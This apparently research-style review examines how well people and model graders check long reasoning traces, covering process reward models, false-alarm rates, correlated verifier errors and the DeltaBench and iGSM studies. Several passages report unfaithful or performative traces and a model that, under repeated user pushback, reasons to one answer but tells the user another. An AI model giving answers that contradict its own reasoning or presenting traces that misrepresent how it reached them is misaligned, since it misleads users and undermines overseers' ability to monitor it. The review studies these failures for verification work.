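# Checking long reasoning traces: how well people and models find the errors, compared with checking short solutions and final answers

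## What is being checked, and why length should matter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, usually called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace includes false starts, rechecks and dropped attempts as well as the steps that lead to the answer. The user then gets something much shorter, a final answer that often comes with a written solution. A solution is an orderly argument that the model presents after its trace or in place of one. Traces can be very long. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-0528, and its traces averaged 18,954 tokens. At fifty tokens per step, that is about 380 steps.

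Some people check reasoning traces to decide whether to trust an answer when there is no answer key, and others to see how a model came to do something it should not have done. The checker may be a person or a model grader, which is another model that judges the text. Researchers developed step-by-step checking on solutions of roughly six to eleven steps, so it may not work on traces with several hundred.

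### One problem, three texts

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling with a school algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator.

The final answer is 14. A written solution takes two lines: call the numerator x, so that the denominator is 3x − 7; then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. A reasoning trace for the same problem might run like this invented one:

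1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 7 less 3 times the numerator, so 7 − 3x.
3. Then x/(7 − 3x) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 14 − 6x.
4. So 11x = 14 and x = 14/11.
5. That is an odd numerator. Read it again: 7 less than 3x is 3x − 7.
6. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 6x − 14.
7. So x = 14.
8. Check: 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 = 2/5.

Someone could put four different questions to these texts.

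| | Final answer | Written solution | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is every step valid? | No steps to check | Yes | No, step 2 is wrong |
| Did an unrepaired error affect the answer? | Unknown | No | No, step 5 withdraws the error |
| Does the text reflect what produced the answer? | Nothing to read | Unknown | Unknown |

The final-answer check is the only one in the table that doesn't require reading the trace, so it takes the same effort however long the trace is.

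*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a step check. The verifier takes the problem and the steps so far, and answers yes or no on the newest step, assuming the earlier steps are correct. It accepts a trace only if it answers yes at every step; otherwise it reports the first step that gets a no. On the trace above, it stops at step 2. The definition does not specify what the verifier outputs after the first no, so the recovery at step 5 does not affect the verdict.

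Whether an unrepaired error affected the answer depends on which steps build on which. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for labelling steps on this basis. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a wrong step, without correcting it or starting afresh, is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or opens a sound new approach is right again. By these rules, steps 2 to 4 are wrong and steps 5 to 8 are right, even though the algebra in steps 3 and 4 is correct. Someone deciding whether to rely on the answer of 14 needs these labels more than they need to know that step 2 is false.

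The last row of the table concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. The fraction problem has been public for years, so a model might remember the 14 and write the same eight steps. Checking the algebra would not reveal this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracks the probability that a model assigns to its answer as the trace proceeds. It analyzes 314 instances in which a detector had flagged steps that look like checking but seem idle. The committed answer never changed across the 1,704 flagged steps, and 90.1% of them moved the probability by less than 0.001. The flagged steps made up 30.9% of the steps in an average instance. The detector chose these instances because they contained idle steps, so the percentages do not give the rate for traces in general. But a line like step 8 would read as a valid check whether or not it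 affected the answer.

### Where step checking came from

The practice dates from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They asked annotators to mark the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The training data had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, a little over six steps each.

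They reported final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Their "trace" is what this report calls a written solution. A model that learned from final answers alone and a model that learned to imitate human solutions had almost the same final-answer error, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. The annotators did not agree closely, even on six-step arithmetic. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators must mark an error and 31.7% if one is enough.

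Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the harder MATH dataset and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step for correctness. When the PRM chose among many candidate solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of a reward model trained only on final answers. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This loses little information when a solution never revisits earlier steps, because the steps after a mistake usually inherit it. If a trace doubles back, though, the labels leave out the later steps that determine whether the mistake mattered.

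### How false alarms add up

A false alarm is a valid step, or a correct trace, that a checker marks as wrong. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and it is low whenever either is low. Some papers instead treat valid steps as the positives. Yang and colleagues do this, and they report a recall of 0.972 and a precision of 0.634 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This PRM therefore passed nearly all the valid steps, but over a third of the steps it passed were wrong.

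Suppose a checker wrongly flags each valid step with probability f, independently of the other steps. A trace of n valid steps then gets no flags with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The table uses f = 1%. Its last two columns assume that one step is wrong and that the checker catches it 80% of the time.

| Steps | Sound trace passes with no flag | Expected false alarms on a sound trace | Share of expected flags that are right | F1 |
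|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 81% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 45% | 0.57 |
| 400 | 2% | 4 | 17% | 0.28 |

In a 20-step trace, the checker raises an average of 0.8 correct flags and 0.19 false ones, so 81% of its flags are correct (0.8/0.99). In a 400-step trace, the average number of false flags rises to 3.99, and 17% of flags are correct (0.8/4.79). The checker's recall and its false-alarm rate per valid step, f, are the same in every row. For a sound 400-step trace to pass as often as a sound 20-step one, f would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 valid steps.

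A checker's f may be higher than 1%. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports a false reject rate of 11.4% and a false accept rate of 9.7% for its verifier on GSM8K problems, and describes this as strong. If a checker wrongly rejects 11.4% of sound five-step solutions, f is about 2.4%, and at that rate fewer than one sound 400-step trace in ten thousand would pass. A checker can lower f by flagging fewer steps, but then it misses more errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling model graders to look for missing premises raised detection of these omissions to 90%, but the graders also raised false alarms on half of the clean reasoning chains. With a prompt that listed several error types, they caught 79% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of the clean chains.

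Many PRMs use the same multiplication. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Twenty steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.82, while four hundred steps at the same probability give 0.02. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) treats the length bias of such raw products as established. *CoLD* (2025) found that response length influences PRM scores more generally, and added a length penalty and a bias estimator to counter this.

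The share of sound traces that pass depends on whether the checker's mistakes are independent. Suppose that a checker raises no false alarms on nine traces in ten, but wrongly flags 10% of the steps on the tenth, perhaps because it misreads the notation. Its average false-alarm rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of sound 400-step traces now pass, compared with 2% when the mistakes were independent. The average is also still four false alarms per trace, with forty in one trace out of ten and none in the rest. The 17% therefore stays the same, because an expected count does not depend on whether mistakes are correlated.

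A verifier's mistakes do cluster, at least across answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's mistakes when it graded eight answers to the same prompt, as in GRPO, a common training method. At that correlation, eight verdicts carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero when answers differed only in formatting, and 0.38 to 0.69 when the verifier had to parse a fraction, a root or an interval. The steps of one trace also share notation and subject matter, so mistakes in checking them are probably not independent either, though the 0.53 figure does not apply to them.

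The value of f may also change. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tests verifiers on 929 solutions with no wrong step, where every reported error is a false alarm, and on 929 with errors. Verifiers became more lenient when their context included earlier rounds of auditing and repair. A grader that works through hundreds of steps in one sitting might drift in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this.

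Repeating a noisy check removes fewer errors when its verdicts are correlated. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a verifier that must accept an answer several times. Half the answers are wrong at the start, and a single check accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the checks err independently, 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks are wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer correlate at 0.3, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. The errors that survive the early checks are the ones this verifier tends to miss, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. If there are errors it never catches, no number of repeats will remove them. The result is theoretical, with only synthetic tests, and concerns repeated checks of one answer.

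Han advises using a different checker instead of repeating the same one, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives this advice some empirical support. Adding a review by a different model brought coverage to 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews of the same kind. The comparison was retrospective, and runs of the same review ranged from 29 matched errors to 56.

The table also assumes that the long trace contains one real error, just as the short one does, and this assumption matters more for the 17%. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that under a constant error rate the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so long traces are very likely to contain an error. If one step in twenty is wrong at any length, a 400-step trace has 20 errors. The checker catches 16 of them and adds 3.8 false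 alarms, which brings its precision back to 81%. But if the trace still reached the right answer, most of those errors were harmless or the model repaired them, and someone looking for an error that decides the outcome has about 20 flags to sort through.

### What may pull the other way

A trace may be long because it spells things out. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats a task as a choice among many possible answers, with error growing as a power law in the number of options. Splitting one large choice into a sequence of smaller ones can therefore reduce error substantially, up to an optimal depth beyond which more steps do not help. This result is about the model solving the problem, but a checker could plausibly benefit from small steps in the same way. If a trace has twenty times as many steps, though, the checker's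 false-alarm rate per step has to fall about twentyfold to keep false alarms per trace from rising.

That can happen for arithmetic, because a calculator can do the checking. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes local checks that take 22 to 25 milliseconds each and need no second language model. The paper acknowledges that these checks cannot establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises. Steps 3 and 4 of the invented trace would pass such a check, because the mistake was in reading the question. Most failed traces seem to be like this one in having no false arithmetic. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) builds a detector from the equations that a trace states, and 67.1% of the failed traces contained no false equation. The detector would still rank a random failed trace as more suspect than a random successful one about 74% of the time, compared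 with 50% by chance.

The other reason for optimism about length is that a later step can retract an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) distinguishes linear arguments, in which an error persists, from arguments with backtracking, in which a later step may correct it. The paper therefore proposes treating reasoning as a graph whose nodes a later step can modify or delete. Graders trained on linear solutions do not allow for such corrections. Yang and colleagues gave three PRMs two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one in which the model made mistakes and corrected them. Acceptance fell from 98% on the error-free set to 88% on the self-corrected set for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and from 79% to 27% for MathShepherd-PRM-7B. Rejecting a self-corrected solution is defensible as a check of its steps, since it does contain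 a wrong one, but is a false alarm as a verdict on whether the final argument holds up.

Automatic step labels have the same problem. A common method has a model continue from a given step several times and counts the step as right if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A model that can correct itself will often reach the right answer from a wrong step, which then gets counted as right. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions this way with two different models, and the labels agreed on only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as the number of steps rose. So part of any decline a benchmark shows on long traces could come from its labels.

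*FoE* (2026), however, describes the share of errors that self-reflection corrects as extremely limited. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that what models write after their first candidate answer mostly confirms it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which uses GPT-5 to classify rechecks in the traces of Qwen3-8B, found that the overwhelming majority corrected nothing. Many of the extra steps therefore recheck earlier work. Each gives a checker another chance to raise a false alarm, although it will probably be the same one as before.

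Length can also help, because a longer record gives the verifier more evidence. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tests verdicts on whole records of agents that operate computers and websites. Averaged over three models, verifier performance tended to rise with the length of the record on both benchmarks. This does not contradict the table above, because a verdict on the whole record involves no multiplication over steps.

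### Length and difficulty

Harder problems produce longer traces, which is the main obstacle to isolating the effect of length in ordinary benchmark results. In the experiments of Hassid and colleagues, R1-0528 averaged 16,862 tokens and 83.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. On the harder HMMT problems of February 2025, it averaged 21,444 tokens and 68.2% accuracy. If a grader did worse on the HMMT traces, the cause could be the extra length (roughly 4,600 tokens), the harder mathematics, or the larger share of wrong answers.

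Comparing traces of different lengths for the same question avoids this problem. Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question. For R1-0528 on HMMT, the shortest trace for each question led to the right answer 83.3% of the time and the longest 40.0%. Averaged over the mathematics sets, the gap between shortest and longest was widest for an Nvidia model, at 34.5 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the longest traces were again the least accurate, but R1-0528's shortest traces were no more accurate than randomly chosen ones.

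Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, made the comparison more systematically. They ran ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems from six difficulty levels and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, generating 16 traces per question. They subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy from the values for its traces, then correlated the remainders, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not drive the result. Within a question, shorter traces were more accurate for most models on both datasets. In mathematics, the pattern was clearest at the three hardest levels. It was mixed on easy problems, where some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

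They then looked for a feature of the traces that might explain the link between length and wrong answers. A language model turned each trace into a graph of steps and marked the abandoned branches. The share of steps in those branches, called the failed-step fraction, predicted wrong answers for all ten models on both datasets, more consistently than length did. "Failed" here means abandoned, so a failed step may contain no error, and a trace with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

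A retracted error can still matter, because a line of reasoning that the model has dropped, and that no longer supports anything in the argument, can make the rest of the trace more likely to go wrong. Feng and colleagues took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut each one off at an abandoned branch, and let the model continue eight times with the branch and eight times without it. DeepSeek R1, continuing from the last abandoned branch, reached the right answer 9.7% of the time with the branch in place and 23.8% of the time without it. Across both models and both cutting points, removing the branch raised accuracy by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points. All these traces had originally gone wrong, so the size of the effect in traces that recover is unknown.

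Smaller studies of code have found failed attempts to be longer than successful ones in some cases and shorter in others. *SEER* (2025) compares attempts at the same programming problem, and failed attempts were longer on both problems it examined. For one model on the easier problem, failed attempts averaged 2,037 tokens and successful ones 850. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), one Gemini model's successful attempts at hard tasks averaged 13.75 steps and its failed attempts 8.10. That comparison is across different tasks, so it cannot separate the effect of length from other differences between the tasks.

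These studies show that long traces are more often wrong. None of them tested a checker, so they don't show whether long traces are also harder to check. The link between length and error can mislead anyone who measures graders. For most of the models that Feng and colleagues tried, picking the shortest of 64 traces beat picking at random. A grader that marked long traces as wrong would therefore beat chance at predicting wrong answers without reading the steps.

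## How often a correct answer comes with an invalid trace

Uesato and colleagues showed that when people mark the steps, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning depends on whose marks are used. A program gives a single figure because it applies the same rule to every step, however long the trace is. But models rarely write traces in a form that a program can read.

### Problems with a known derivation

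Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a generator of synthetic grade-school problems. One problem says that each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut), that each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and that each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. It also gives an irrelevant quantity, the number of walruses in an estuary. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has. The correct trace defines one quantity per step: 18 ilea, 21 manatees, 21 salivary glands, then the organs per manatee and the organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every quantity lies between 0 and 22, and 21 + 18 is 16.

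The generator records which other quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can check every step. A trace is valid if it uses only names it has already defined, takes exactly the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right, and ends by defining the quantity in the question. The program separately compares the model's answer with the true one. The program checks a step's inputs by name, not value, so a step that adds the 21 manatees to the ilea, when it should add the 21 salivary glands, fails even though its total is right.

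The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The training traces had no false starts or rechecks, so the results apply more directly to written solutions than to the traces of a reasoning model.

The main model learned only from valid traces. On problems within its training range, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. On harder problems, the share of right answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

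This increase can't be attributed to length alone, because the problems with more operations were also less like the ones the model was trained on, which had at most 15. The increase came from a rise in the number of invalid traces. Between 20 and 23 operations, the share of all traces that were invalid rose from 20% to 58%, while the share of invalid traces that ended in a right answer stayed at about a third.

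At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. The program could reject 366 of these without looking at the problem, mostly because the trace did not parse. In one such trace, the model had written a capital U for a variable it had defined as a lowercase u. The other 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In 377 of them, a step used the wrong input:

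- In 234, the wrong input or the result of the step happened to have the right value.
- In 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected later steps, but the answer came out the same.
- In 4, the trace never used the wrong value again.

Such coincidences happen easily in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and the correct answer is 0 in about 15% of the problems. Ordinary arithmetic would probably produce fewer, so the 31.6% figure is a poor guide to other kinds of problem. The type of error is more likely to recur in them. Checking only the arithmetic would have found no errors in any of the 384 traces, and a judge that responds to fluent text might also have passed them all.

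### Training on bad traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces they had corrupted. In one condition, they scrambled the words and symbols in the opening sentences. In another, they paired each problem with the trace from an unrelated problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 | Right answers with an invalid trace |
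|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 0.5% at 15, 31.6% at 23 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 | All |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 | All |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 | All |
| None, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 | No trace |

The model trained on lightly scrambled traces was as accurate as the one trained on valid traces, but it never wrote a valid trace. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the trained model was still three times as accurate on 15-operation problems as the model that wrote no trace. So a trace can help a model reach the answer even if no one could follow it as a derivation.

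The model trained on traces from unrelated problems did slightly worse than the answer-only model, and the problems it got right were mostly short ones that need no written working. It still answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, each time with a well-formed trace for an unrelated problem, so a check of the final answer alone would pass all of them.

A trace with no unnecessary steps is also weak evidence about how the model works. Earlier researchers noticed that iGSM models compute only the quantities they need and took this as a sign of planning, but this behavior came largely from the training examples. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model.

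### A sound trace followed by a wrong answer

The opposite mismatch, a valid trace followed by a wrong answer, can occur when a user pushes back. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times in a row. Some challenges expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to experts or to majority opinion, and two suggested a particular wrong answer. None offered new evidence. After one "Are you sure?", the model worked through an anatomy question again and concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but told the user it was D.

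To measure how common this is, the researchers took every question that the model first got right and later got wrong, and checked whether the trace before the first wrong reply still reached the right answer. They ran the model with thinking mode on and, for the two multiple-choice sets, also with it off.

| Questions | Thinking | Right answers that flipped | Trace still right at the first flip (95% interval) |
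|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, four options | On | 12.0% | 50.7% (39–62) |
| MT-Consistency, four options | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% (9–19) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | On | 17.5% | 50.0% (35–65) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% (9–24) |
| MT-Consistency without the options | On | 25.4% | 55.1% (43–66) |
| GSM8K, numerical answers | On | 4.3% | 32.0% (17–52) |

With thinking on, the model was much harder to talk out of a right answer on MT-Consistency. Flips in which the trace did not favour the right answer fell from about 26% of the questions to 6%, while flips in which it did rose from about 4% to 6% (50.7% of 12.0%). Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but these rates suggest a milder reading, that thinking mainly prevented the first kind of flip.

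The GSM8K figure rests on only 25 flips. The researchers suggest that it is lower because the numerical answer is the last step of the working, so the two are less likely to differ. The figure with thinking off was 13%, but it ranged from 15% to 40% in an earlier version of the experiment with five sizes of Qwen3. With thinking on, it ranged from 51% to 82% in that version and was higher than with thinking off at every size. Tests on other model families provide little evidence, with only 9 to 21 flips each.

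A program could not extract the conclusions from these free-form traces, so Qwen3-32B itself identified the option each one reached. It did not see the question or the correct answer, so its task was narrower than grading. GPT-4o did the same for 100 traces that had been classed as right, based on Qwen3-32B's reading, but were followed by a wrong answer. It named the same option for 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option for one. Both judges read at most 6,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,500 tokens, so their agreement does not rule out that some longer traces changed their conclusion outside that portion.

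When Li and colleagues rewrote the answer to match the trace whenever the two disagreed, accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points on the two multiple-choice sets. Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure also mentions the user's wrong option, which the model may pick up when it rewrites the answer. Rewriting also does harm when the original answer is right and the trace is wrong. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check the answer again, but it does not show which of the two is correct.

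### Whether the trace is enough to reach the answer

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, so the reward does not favour a trace that others can follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects the traces of small models.

Their main test of readability, called sufficiency of reasoning, removes the stated answer from the trace and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which is told to follow the steps and report the answer they lead to. GPT-4o-mini does this twice, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. A vague trace tends to score 0 because GPT-4o-mini needs the question to fill the gaps.

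This test is lenient. The two readings have to match each other, but not the model's own answer. A trace can also score 1 with steps missing, and its steps don't have to be valid. The choice of reader seems to matter little, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.97.

A second measure tests whether the model used the trace. The researchers cut the trace off at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and record how much the probability of its final answer differs from the probability with the full trace. If the average difference is near zero, the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

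Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. Training generally raised accuracy, but sufficiency fell on 17 of the tasks and the second measure fell on 19. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model that learned to answer directly did about as well as one that learned to reason first. The model did not need the trace to reach the answer, so training on answers did nothing to keep the trace informative. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's entire trace for a number puzzle became "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt.

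On the hardest problems of the MATH dataset, however, sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. For more than half the traces, the reader's result still depended on having the question.

Longer traces scored higher on sufficiency in this study, with a correlation of 0.59 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the prompts allowed at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and many of the shortest traces contained only a restatement of the task or a bare plan. The correlation therefore shows that a trace can be too short to check, but not how length affects sufficiency in traces of 19,000 tokens.

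The first of two remedies that worked was to show the model some good traces before reinforcement learning. The researchers tested this on eight tasks where sufficiency had dropped to nearly zero, using traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, which they had asked to explain each step as if to a student. With two or eight examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.45 to 0.5. With 512, it reached about 0.75, and final accuracy also rose, from around 30% to as much as 63%.

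The second remedy was to add the sufficiency score to the reward. Sufficiency rose and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and much of the gain remained. They did not repeat the training with other random seeds because of the cost of calling the reader model.

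Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already trained models to write reasoning that is easier to verify, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their work inspired the sufficiency measure. Yu and colleagues extend their approach by rewarding accuracy and readability together in open models.

### Translating a trace so that software can check it

A translator can try to give traces in ordinary language the structure that iGSM has from the start. In *VeryTrace*, one model call reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. A second call also reads the reasoning and rewrites it as a sequence of typed steps, each with the earlier claims it depends on. For instance, "Compute x = 2 × 15" becomes an expression that software can run.

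Software then checks that no step relies on a later one, redoes the calculations, and tests any constraint that the translator could write as a formula. A model checks the rest, such as whether a deduction follows from its premises. If any check fails, the system identifies the faulty step and prompts the original model to try again, up to five times.

The thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B improved from 83.3% to 90.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, a gain of two problems out of 30. A simpler method, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, gained one. The improvement was clearer on 300 robot-planning tasks, where success rose from 60% to 89%, compared with 70% for the simpler method. The two methods did equally well on questions about family relationships. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest relative gain on AIME, going from one problem solved to eight, but the stronger Qwen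 model did the translating and auditing, and its feedback may explain part of the gain.

The share of checks that software can do depends on the subject. On AIME, it handled 81% of the calculation checks but only 11% of the constraint checks. On the family questions, it handled under 3% of each kind. When a model took over all of the software's checks, the number of correct AIME answers fell by two, and success on the largest planning tasks fell from 82% to 77%.

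The translation can introduce errors. A translator given the reasoning may leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates, which makes a bad trace look sound, so the first call gets only the problem. Merging the two calls lowered success on a set of small planning tasks from 95% to 88% and on AIME by one problem, but slightly raised it on the family questions. The separation is incomplete because the second call is instructed to add any assumptions stated in the reasoning, so a false assumption could still enter the context used to check the steps.

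*VeryTrace* also tests whether better translations lead to better verdicts. A model rated the translations of 400 planning traces, and the average rating was 7.72 out of ten where the verdict was correct and 7.55 where it was wrong. Either translation quality explains few of the wrong verdicts, or the ratings did not reflect the faults that caused them.

The method has not been tested on the kind of trace that a reasoning model writes for itself. For AIME, the model is prompted to write small numbered steps with premises, and the system accepts a trace only if every step passes. If a model misreads the question at step 2 and corrects itself at step 5, its trace could therefore fail, as it would under an ordinary step check. The number of checks also grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each failed attempt requires another round of translation and checking.

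### What each check misses

We can use the iGSM counts to compare a final-answer check with a step check on the same traces. Suppose someone has no answer key and accepts an answer only if its trace is valid.

| Operations | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, valid traces only | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 96.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 93.7% | 31.6% |

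On the hardest problems, filtering with the step check raises the share of right answers from 58% to 94%, but discards nearly a third of the right answers. Checking against an answer key would keep all 2,376 right answers, including 750 with invalid derivations. Accepting those derivations is harmless if only the answer matters, but not if someone plans to reuse the method or to infer from the trace how the model works.

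Traces with wrong answers can pass the step check because the program tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. One trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile. It passed because its inputs and arithmetic were correct, although its answer was 22 and the true answer was 20. All 20 traces that passed with wrong answers at 15 operations had an error of this kind.

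Checking only the trace would also miss the flips Li and colleagues found, because the error comes after the reasoning ends. To catch them, a checker has to compare the trace's conclusion with the answer the user receives. This requires no answer key and little extra reading, even for a long trace.

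## How well model graders find errors in annotated long traces

A program can check iGSM traces because the generator supplies the correct derivation. For traces in ordinary language, people first have to mark the errors, and researchers then compare a grader's marks with the human ones. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues did this with DeltaBench, their collection of 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The graders they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are dated, but newer work still uses the dataset.

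### Building DeltaBench

He and colleagues gathered public questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and sampled them evenly across difficulty levels. The three models answered the questions, and automatic checks separated right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, 72% of the 7,534 answers were right. The annotators received mainly traces that ended in wrong answers, because each trace cost about $15 to annotate and sound traces would have yielded few errors.

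The traces average 4,418 tokens. The longest has 13,246, which is still shorter than the average R1-0528 trace on competition mathematics (18,954).

Marking every step of such a trace is slow, and many steps are too small to be worth judging. He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 group consecutive steps into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or verifying a calculation. They split any section of more than 50 steps. The traces have 2 to 53 sections, with an average of 16. For each section, annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether it changed strategy, helped to reach the right answer, contained an error, or included a successful recheck. If they found an error, they noted the step where it began, explained it and wrote a correction. A section counts as wrong if it contains any error, so a grader can get credit for flagging the right section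 even if it identifies the wrong step as the error.

The annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about 68% of the rechecks useless. Ordinary traces probably contain less waste, because He et al. count a recheck as effective if it leads to the right answer, and their collection leans toward traces that never reach it, though the count included some that do.

### What the graders found

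He et al. tested two kinds of grader, critics and process reward models (PRMs). The critics were general language models that read the whole trace and listed every section with an error. The PRMs scored each section, and a section counted as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the mean for the whole dataset.

Suppose that sections 5, 6 and 11 of a 16-section trace are wrong, and a critic flags 5, 9, 11 and 14. Two of its four flags are right, so its precision is 50%. It found two of the three wrong sections, so its recall is 67%. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57. DeltaBench uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each trace. If the critic flags nothing in a second trace that has one wrong section, it scores 0 there and its average drops to 0.29. Calculating F1 on the pooled sections of both traces would have given 0.50. Macro-F1 therefore heavily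 penalizes a grader that misses every error in some traces, even if it does well on others.

| Grader | Type | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | Critic | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
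| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

Even the best critic missed over 40% of the wrong sections, and most of the sections it flagged were correct. The reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o1-preview and o1-mini) did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Some of the failures had little to do with spotting errors. He and colleagues found that o1-preview often assumed a trace was correct without examining it, and that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to answer the question themselves instead of grading the trace.

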